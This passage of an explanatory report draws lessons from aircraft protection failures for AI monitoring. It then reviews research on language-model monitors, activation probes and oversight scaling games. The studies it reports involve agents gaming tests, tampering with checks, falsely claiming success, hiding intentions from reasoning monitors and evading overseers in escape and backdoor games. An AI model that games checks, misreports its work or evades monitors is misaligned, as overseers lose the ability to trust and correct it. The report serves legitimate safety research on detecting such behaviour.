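| First spike begins | false | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds later, during the second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (new average) |

At an angle of attack of 26°, the aircraft would have been stalling. Stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4° to lower the nose. Another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began climbing back.

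The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The stall protection had responded correctly to the number it received. This was in effect a false alarm, and the response to it caused the injuries.

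### Why the backups didn't prevent a second dive

Each flight computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel that repeated the command channel's calculations. Different teams had written the software for the two channels from the same specification, much as Knight and Leveson's students had. Both channels therefore applied the 1.2-second rule and accepted the false value.

The monitoring channel detected a fault only because the two channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times and so briefly disagreed about where the elevators should be. As a result, another computer took over the elevators from the first. It used the same filter, and a later series of spikes caused the second dive. By then enough computers had recorded faults that the system switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The ATSB concluded that this fault detection would normally have prevented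 a long series of full-strength dives.

Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing another one. The original filter, which came from the A320, did not hold old values. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the system rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second rule.

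The safety assessment of the new filter had listed the outcome, a downward pitch that the crew couldn't counteract. But it identified only one possible cause, two units giving false data at the same time, and put the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. That estimate may well have been right for simultaneous failures, but it didn't cover repeated spikes from one unit, because neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen that fault before.

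The ATSB did estimate a rate from the fleet's flight hours. A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with only one such dive, which was within the limit of one in 10 million hours for a failure this serious. However, a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, and the upper end is twice the limit.

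The low rate also reflects how seldom the units produced spikes. The ATSB knew of only three flights with this fault, including Flight 72. On another, in December 2008, the crew promptly switched off the faulty unit under a procedure Airbus had introduced after the accident. The filter was much less reliable when this fault occurred than one failure in 28 million hours suggests.

Airbus issued the first version of that procedure eight days after the accident. It then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that makes the computers reject the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software by November 2009.

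### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a false reading led to the loss of the aircraft. The software involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusts the aircraft's trim automatically. Trim is the adjustment of the tail so that the aircraft holds a chosen attitude without constant pressure on the controls. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

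Like a runtime monitor, MCAS compared a measurement with a threshold and could then act against the pilot's wishes, so the accidents are relevant to any monitor with that power. MCAS was not strictly a runtime monitor, because it was designed to change how the aircraft handled rather than to check another system and hand control to a fallback.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the aircraft had a newly installed but faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The previous flight had similar problems, but nobody fixed them because the entry in the defect record was incomplete. The faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS, a system Boeing hadn't told pilots existed.

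The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and failures in maintenance and by the crew. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes their definition of a contributing factor, which covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

A persistent false reading is especially dangerous when a function can act repeatedly. If the nose is too high, lowering it reduces the angle of attack, and the function no longer has a reason to act. But if the sensor is wrong by a large, constant amount, the reading can stay above the threshold even after the nose has dropped. MCAS could then pause and move the trim again, so that several limited movements added up to a large one. By contrast, the spikes on Flight 72 each lasted less than a second, and the commands ended soon after them.

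Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS after it received false angle-of-attack data, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart objected to the final report. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that both agencies accepted Boeing's role but also considered pilot error a critical factor. The NTSB found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It also called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash.

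The agencies did not dispute that false data from one sensor had triggered MCAS. They disagreed mainly about whether the crew could then have prevented the accident. If a better response would have saved the aircraft, the crew's actual response and the design of MCAS could both be contributing factors in the ATSB's sense. A designer would still have reason to fix MCAS, since the next crew might respond no better.

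Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing changed the aircraft. The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree significantly. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the trim further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

### US Airways Flight 1549

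The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), its report on the 2009 Hudson River landing, presents automatic protection more favourably, though not entirely so. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

The stall protection was available partly because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine, immediately after the bird strike. The checklist for losing both engines included this step, but it assumed the failure would happen above 20,000 feet. The crew had only about 3,000 feet and never reached that step. The NTSB concluded that the captain's action improved the outcome by keeping the electrical power and the flight protections on.

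The captain then flew more slowly than intended. For the last 200 feet, the aircraft was about 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but warnings about hitting the ground take priority over it. Fifteen of these sounded in the last 300 feet, and the NTSB thought they had probably suppressed the speed warning. The crew already knew they were about to reach the surface, so these warnings were of no use to them. A separate checklist for landing on water included switching the ground warnings off, but the one the crew was using did not.

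The protection let the captain pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall, but it also weakened his nose-up commands in the last 100 feet, as he tried to soften the landing. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, although the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°. It was descending at 12.5 feet per second, and the impact damaged the fuselage. In *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration puts it more strongly, stating that the protection "inhibited the flare", the final raising of the nose.

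The NTSB put more weight on the low speed. It found that the low speed led to the high angle of attack, which contributed to the difficulty of raising the nose, the fast descent and the damage. Its simulator trials also suggest that the landing would have been hard in any case. Pilots who knew what was coming made 12 usable attempts to reach the water at a descent angle of about 0.5°. In 11 attempts the angle was between 1.5° and 3.6°, compared with 3.4° in the real landing. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and then let the speed fall.

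The investigators therefore credited the protection with preventing a stall, but also found that it had only partly followed the pilot's commands, in a way that Airbus's training didn't cover. They recommended teaching pilots about this behavior.

### Inputs, authority and disengagement

A protective function needs independent inputs, and having several sensors doesn't guarantee independence. With one sensor, software often can't distinguish a false reading from a real emergency. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can outvote one bad sensor unless the other two share a problem, as the sensors on the right of the A340 did in 1991. The A330 had three units, but they didn't protect it because the filter briefly used a value it hadn't compared with the others.

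Another safeguard is to compare different kinds of measurement. The ATSB mentions checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose to the horizon. The two are nearly equal in steady level flight, so a reading of 50.6° should look wrong if the nose is only a few degrees above the horizon, even without a second angle-of-attack sensor.

When a false reading gets through, the harm it can do depends on how much authority the automatic functions have. The A330's automatic functions could move the elevators only so far, and they had further restrictions near the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only if the reading stayed high for two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The high-speed function didn't work at landing speeds. In Airbus's simulations of a dive triggered by false data just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost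 less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Limiting each action is not enough if the software can keep repeating it, as the original MCAS could.

Pilots also need a way to disengage the function and enough information to know when to do so. MAX pilots could stop MCAS by cutting off power to the electric trim, but the Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed. The Qantas crew received a stream of warnings, many of them false, and before the first dive none indicated a problem with the flight controls. Even a clearly labelled switch wouldn't have helped during that dive, because the command lasted less than two seconds. A switch can only stop later interventions, so the safety of the first one depends on good inputs and limited authority.

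Software can turn itself off faster than a person could, as the redesigned MCAS does when its sensors disagree. This reduces false alarms but leaves the aircraft without the function. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the MAX without it. The choice is harder for stall protection, because an emergency that disrupts a sensor or the power supply may also be when the pilot most needs protection. If the captain of Flight 1549 hadn't started the auxiliary power unit, he would have had to judge for himself how far he could pull back without stalling.

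## Experiments with language models as monitors

A language model that monitors an agent reads a record of what the agent did and returns a judgement. Unlike aircraft protection software, it usually has no measurement to compare with a limit. Researchers can find out how often it is right only by testing it on cases where they already know the answer.

### How researchers test a monitor

Most experiments follow the same steps:

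1. Researchers collect transcripts, which record an agent's messages, commands and results.
2. They label each transcript harmful or harmless, using evidence that they keep from the monitor.
3. They give each transcript to the monitor with a prompt describing what to look for. The monitor returns a suspicion score, often between 0 and 1, or just a yes or no.
4. They apply a fixed threshold to the scores and calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

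Labelling is usually the hardest step. The UK government's AI Security Institute adjusted its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating that people had found by hand. People probably find the obvious cases first, so such an estimate may be too low. Other researchers produce the bad behaviour themselves, so they know the labels from the start, but it may not resemble what agents do on their own.

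### Twenty-two models on one test

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half of the samples contain misbehaviour, and each of those has a harmless partner that responds to the same task. There are three categories:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as a program with a security hole, paired with a secure version.
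- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples). Yang and colleagues added a wrong hint to a question, such as "I am certain that the answer is D". They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it.
- Specification gaming (876 samples), where a response appears to succeed but defeats the purpose of the task. One request asked for a memo with three academic references and mentioned that the checker didn't verify whether references were real.

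The monitors gave a yes or no. In one version of the prompt they gave only the verdict, and in another they also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. Yang and colleagues give these overall results for four of the monitors:

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
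| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |

Across all 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Three of the four monitors above fit that pattern, but Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence.

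A model's size did not reliably predict how well it worked as a monitor. The smallest open model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the highest miss rate. But gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion, had a higher miss rate than a model with 4 billion, and the lowest false alarm rate of all. Llama-3.1-70B had the third-lowest miss rate and the second-highest false alarm rate. Much of the difference between these models seems to come from how readily they answer yes, rather than how well they distinguish good behaviour from bad.

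Miss rates also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. With the verdict-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety violations but 33% of sycophancy cases. A monitor can point to the faulty line in an insecure program. But a sycophantic answer is a wrong answer with an argument for it, so the monitor has to work out the right answer or notice that the hint influenced the argument.

At a base rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 4,200 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's alarms would be correct. However, many of the harmless samples are responses to requests that Yang and colleagues designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Most of an agent's ordinary work is very different from such requests, so the false alarm rate on it would probably be much lower.

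### What training a monitor changed

Yang and colleagues also trained a small monitor, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on up to 153,581 labelled examples covering safety violations and sycophancy. The examples did not cover specification gaming, so the gaming samples tested whether the training carried over to a behaviour it had not included.

Training only on insecure code cut the monitor's miss rate in that category from 59% to 0% and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But the same monitor then missed 86% of gaming in coding tasks, up from 49% before the training. When trained on simple sycophancy questions instead, the monitor missed between 1% and 21% of misbehaviour in each category, but flagged at least 64% of the harmless samples in every category.

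Training on everything gave these results for gaming in coding tasks, including a repeat with the larger Qwen3-8B:

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 49% | 35% |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 70% | 7% |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 43% | 47% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 78% | 0.7% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the higher miss rates as a failure to generalise, but the false alarm rates suggest that training made the larger monitor better at telling gaming from harmless code, as well as much more reluctant to raise an alarm. Before training, it flagged 57% of the gaming and 47% of the harmless code, which is close to guessing. Afterwards it flagged 22% and 0.7%. If one program in 100 involved gaming, about 1% of its alarms would have been correct before training and about 24% after. The 24% figure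 is imprecise, because a rate of 0.7% on a test this size comes from only a few false alarms.

### Cheating or honest failure

An agent that fails at a task can leave a record much like that of an agent that cheats. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test of whether monitors can tell the two apart.

The agent has to match orders with delivery records and submit a report. As it works, it sees a score, which is the share of the orders on its list that it has marked complete. Kezendirane deliberately left two loopholes. The agent can remove unfinished orders from the list, or mark an order complete without having done the work. An honest mistake can produce the same score, as in this example with six orders:

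| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score with the loophole undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six, got three wrong, marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Processed three correctly, marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Processed three correctly, removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows how the labelling works. A program replays the agent's recorded actions, undoes any use of a loophole and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the loophole had inflated it. The label can't show whether the agent was cheating on purpose or confused, because it records only what the agent did.

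The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, was not told to cheat. This strengthens the test because, according to research Kezendirane cites, monitors trained on cheating that researchers asked for often fail on cheating that models pick up during training. In 60 episodes on tasks with four orders, the agent tried a loophole in 14, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the other two, in which the agent tried something else.

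Kezendirane compared three language models and a simple program with two rules, one for each loophole. The models received the full log of actions and a list of the changes each action made, such as removing a required order. One prompt listed the two forbidden actions as the only ones that counted as manipulation. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding progress.

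| Monitor | Prompt | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | List | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B | Effect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | List | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | List | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two-rule program | none | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUC here compares the exploits only with the 29 honest failures whose score was higher than the real progress. Before collecting the data, Kezendirane decided that a monitor would pass if its AUC was at least 0.70 and it flagged at most 20% of honest failures. Gemini passed with both prompts. Llama 8B failed with both because it flagged more than half of the honest failures with one prompt and missed most of the exploits with the other.

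Fourteen exploits is a small sample. Catching 9 of them is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 84%, and the interval for Gemini's AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The evidence that Gemini is better than Llama 8B is a little stronger. With the effect prompt, Gemini caught all four exploits that Llama 8B caught and five more. If the two were equally good, the chance of all five differences favoring Gemini would be 1 in 32.

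The experiment doesn't show that a weak model can monitor a strong one, because Gemini was much better at the task than the agent. Gemini completed 9 of 10 ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 2. The Llama 8B monitor was the same model as the agent. Only Llama 3B was weaker than the agent it monitored, and it caught 2 exploits at best. Experiments that deliberately vary the capability gap are a better guide to its effect.

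The two-rule program also had an advantage, since its rules are the same tests that Kezendirane used to label an exploit attempt. Its result still shows that when an exploit can be defined in terms of recorded events, a few lines of code can beat a language model at detecting it, much as a small automaton can check a formal rule.

Simple methods also did well in a study by Laksh Advani, cited by Kezendirane, of agents that claim success when they have failed. On one benchmark, no language model reached an AUC above 0.65 at spotting these claims, partly because the models relied on surface features such as a confident closing statement. Lightweight statistical classifiers did better.

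### More evidence and more false alarms

Kezendirane also ran the monitors with only the log of actions. Adding the list of changes did not consistently help, although it nearly revealed the answer. For Llama 8B with the list prompt, adding the changes raised the number of exploits caught from 10 to 13, but also raised the number of honest failures flagged from 10 to 20. Gemini caught fewer exploits with the changes, 6 instead of 10 with the list prompt and 9 instead of 11 with the effect prompt.

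A larger follow-up suggests that Llama 8B wasn't reacting to inflated scores. Kezendirane had a weaker agent run the task 300 times, and it failed honestly 162 times. In 160 of those failures, the visible score was lower than the real progress because the agent had forgotten to mark finished work as complete. With the list prompt, Llama 8B still flagged 48% of the honest failures. It also flagged 35% of the honest successes, which means that many of its flags were for ordinary work.

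All of these transcripts were short, with at most 30 actions each. In other research that Kezendirane cites, leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity.

### An exploit that nobody had named

Kezendirane then tried an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders has a score of 50%. If it adds two orders from another batch to its list and completes them, its score rises to 67% (four of six), but it is no closer to finishing the task.

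Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of this padding and 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. The two-rule program flagged none of these 50 episodes. Gemini flagged none of the padded episodes with either prompt, whether or not it received the list of changes. Of its 100 explanations, 82 mentioned the extra work, but it treated these episodes as incomplete tasks rather than manipulation.

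Given its instructions, Gemini was right not to flag the padding with the list prompt. That is harder to excuse with the effect prompt, which covered any action that raised the score without matching progress. With that prompt and only the log, Gemini flagged none of the padding but 7 of the 25 honest failures. One could argue that completing extra orders correctly isn't obviously cheating, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini flagged honest failures.

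Llama 8B, reading the log with the list prompt, flagged all 25 padded episodes and none of the honest ones. But all 25 of its explanations gave the same false reason, that the agent had removed required orders from the list. A reviewer who checked that reason might well dismiss the alarm. When Llama 8B also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the honest failures too, so its success with the log alone seems to have been fragile.

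All the padding came from one script, so the results might differ for other unfamiliar exploits. A third rule would easily catch this exploit, but someone would have to think of the rule first.

### Actions, reasoning or both

Kezendirane's monitors read what the agent did and its final report. A monitor can also read the visible reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write as they work. Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier so that the agent can't use them to sway its decisions. But reading the reasoning can also help a monitor, because agents sometimes state outright in it that they are about to cheat.

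In an early experiment in March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to read the transcripts of reasoning models and look for cheating on programming tasks, such as code that quits and reports success. The title of their paper refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation", meaning that some kinds of training could teach a model to keep plans to cheat out of its reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a larger OpenAI study from December 2025 by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. It includes two transcripts from a programming task that was impossible to do honestly. In one, the agent's reasoning described a trick with the clock as "arguably cheating". In the other, the agent tampered with the tests and told the user that it had made the fix, and nothing in its reasoning revealed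 this.

Guan and colleagues needed labels that didn't depend on the reasoning, and they got them in three ways.

**Impossible tasks.** If no honest program can pass the tests and the agent's program passes, the agent must have cheated.

Experts listed every known way to solve certain mathematics and physics problems, each of which has only a few. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the model's reasoning.

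**Added hints.** Guan and colleagues compare a model's answers with and without a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer. Nobody can label any individual case with certainty, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway.

They work around this by estimating how many answers the hint must have changed. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time by guessing, and 85% of the time with a hint that the answer is D. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers, so a monitor gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of them. This threshold can be lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint causes 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those without losing marks.

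Guan and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one score:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, a coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases scores 0.98. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change with the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

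For the same reason, the score is a poor guide to which monitor to use. In Kezendirane's experiment, Llama 8B would score 0.40 with the list prompt and 0.29 with the effect prompt. The list prompt gets the better score even though it flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, which would make it useless wherever cheating is rare.

### What reading the reasoning adds

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that it worked much better when it read only an agent's reasoning than when it read only the agent's actions and answers. It generally worked best when it read all three. Agents that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which is similarly capable and easier to monitor but uses more compute.

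In another test, a weak monitor overseeing a strong agent did better when it could spend more computation on each case. Extra computation improved its performance more when it could read the agent's reasoning. Designers can therefore improve a small trusted monitor without switching to a more capable model that they have less reason to trust. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helped.

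One exception was a set of tasks in which the agent's tools failed and it sometimes claimed to have finished anyway. This lie takes no planning, so the agent's reasoning often didn't mention it, and the monitor missed cases that it had no way to detect. In the other outcome-based tests, nearly all the misses that Guan and colleagues examined seemed to come from wrong labels. They also report a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final response fooled a monitor, so letting a monitor read more isn't always safer.

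All the monitors were OpenAI models, as were many of the agents. Shared habits of expression may have made OpenAI's agents easier for these monitors to assess than for another developer's models. The false alarm rates also come from test cases, and Guan and colleagues expect lower rates in ordinary use.

A score based on a monitor's performance depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons in French and the monitor doesn't understand French, the monitor will fail even if the reasoning is honest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning text directly. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on difficult problems, but the method doesn't test models that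 are trying to hide something.

### Whether visible reasoning will last

Future models may stop writing down the reasoning that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

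Some early results were reassuring. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitoring became easier at the start of both, then stayed roughly as easy, apart from a noticeable dip in one. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning when asked to.

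By November, OpenAI was more pessimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also solved problems better without written reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

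The two studies are compatible. The earlier one measured how often monitors succeeded, while the newer one measured abilities that would let a model escape such monitoring. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI itself calls the two measures imperfect, but they point to a problem before monitors begin to fail, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that improving text prediction also improves a model's ability to work without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

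When a model's reasoning has become less informative about its output, developers may be able to correct this with an extra stage of training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage that rewards informative reasoning. It doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three. It is not yet known whether the method would work on the largest models or whether its effects would last through later training.

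### Probes that read a model's internal state

If a model stops writing down the information a monitor needs, the monitor might still find it in the model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. An activation probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers while the model runs.

One way to build a probe is to run the model on examples of cheating and of honest work, average the activations for each, and subtract the honest average from the cheating average. The result is a direction, *w*. The probe multiplies each number in a new list of activations *a* by the matching number in *w*, adds the products, and raises an alarm if the total, *w* · *a*, is above a threshold.

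Suppose each state has only two numbers, which average (5, 2) for cheating and (1, 2) for honest work. Then *w* is (4, 0), and a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores is 12. A new state of (4, 7) scores 16 and raises an alarm, while (1, 3) scores 4 and doesn't. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

A probe takes very little compute to run. If it reads 8,000 activations per token, it needs about 8,000 multiplications for each token, whereas a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion.

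Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applied this approach to reward hacking, gaming a task's measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, used simple made-up programming examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use.

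Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught reward hacking that language models reading the visible reasoning had missed. That fits the earlier result from Naagarajan and Streif, whose detector of internal activity beat a language model that read transcripts. But catching cases that another monitor missed doesn't establish either monitor's miss rate, because both may have missed other cases.

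These results are also hard to apply to ordinary use because the base rate of reward hacking was so high. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, across three capable open models and three common tests. Its examples include copying a remembered solution word for word and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more blatant cheating. When reward hacking is this common, even a mediocre probe's alarms would mostly be correct.

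The internet passages point to a possible source of false alarms, since they discuss gaming a measure but their writers weren't gaming anything. A probe that responds to the topic might also respond when an agent reads an article about cheating or checks a colleague's code for it. Testing for this would require harmless transcripts on the same subject, much like the honest failures in Kezendirane's experiment.

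A probe is about as simple as a monitor can be, but it can't be trusted in the way that Sha's bubble sort can. Nobody has proved that a given direction means cheating, and the probe gets all its input from the model it is supposed to check. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't build one. A developer who retrains the model has to retest the probe, because the same direction may no longer mean the same thing.

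## Measurements of the capability gap

An experiment with one agent and a few monitors can't show how much weaker a monitor can be before it stops being useful. Researchers have to pair many monitors with many agents and measure the capability gap in each pair. They also have to choose a measure of capability. Parameter count is a poor choice because it didn't reliably predict how well a monitor did in the test by Yang and colleagues.

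### Rating both sides of a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed a measure from chess, the Elo rating. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader that tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate rating for each. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the evader's is *E*_H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

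The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap there means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

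The next step is to relate general ability to skill at the game. Engels and colleagues propose a curve in three parts. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

- *L*, if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *L* + α(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *U*, if *g* is at least *g*₂.

Below *g*₁, the model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements make no difference. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above *g*₂, the model plays as well as the game allows.

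Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, because the opponent can never add 5. The models wrote programs to play the game. As Chatbot Arena ratings increased, ratings at the game were flat, then rose, then levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit this curve well. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, not just capability.

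A simple monitor can be enough if its performance has reached the upper plateau. The program that checks Sha's sorted list already makes no errors, so a more capable sorting program gains no advantage over it. A weak monitor is at a disadvantage when its task has no upper plateau, or when the monitor is still on the lower plateau and the system it watches has moved beyond it.

### Four oversight games

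Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
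| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, evaders faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, evaders hardly do | 9.4% |

The last column gives the success rate with the best number of intermediate overseers, so a single overseer would do no better. Debate's success rate is higher mainly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. A judge 400 points behind the debaters does only slightly better than chance.

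These figures are extrapolations, because no two of the 14 models were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ran from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, a range of 274 points. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would reach a plateau. The experiments mostly ran between February and April 2025 on models that are now old, and nobody has shown that the slopes are the same for current models.

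An overseer can also win a game without catching harm. In Backdoor Code, it wins if it flags the program or if the evader can't produce a working flaw. Stronger evaders won more often because they produced more working flaws, but those flaws were no more likely to escape detection than the working flaws of weaker models. The overseer's falling success rate in this game is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are better at hiding harm.

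An overseer that called every program suspicious would also win every time under the game's rules, so an operator can't use the ratings to estimate how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

### Chains of overseers

A developer might try to bridge a large capability gap with intermediate models. A trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks one stronger still, until the chain reaches the system people want to use. The first model is trusted for one of the usual reasons, but each later model is trusted because the one before it approved it, so every check has to succeed.

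Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. Let *D* be the gap between them on the task, meaning the final system's rating as an evader minus the first model's rating as an overseer. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*).

With a general gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

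| Number of steps | First overseer and final system level on the task (*D* = 0) | Final system 400 points ahead (*D* = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
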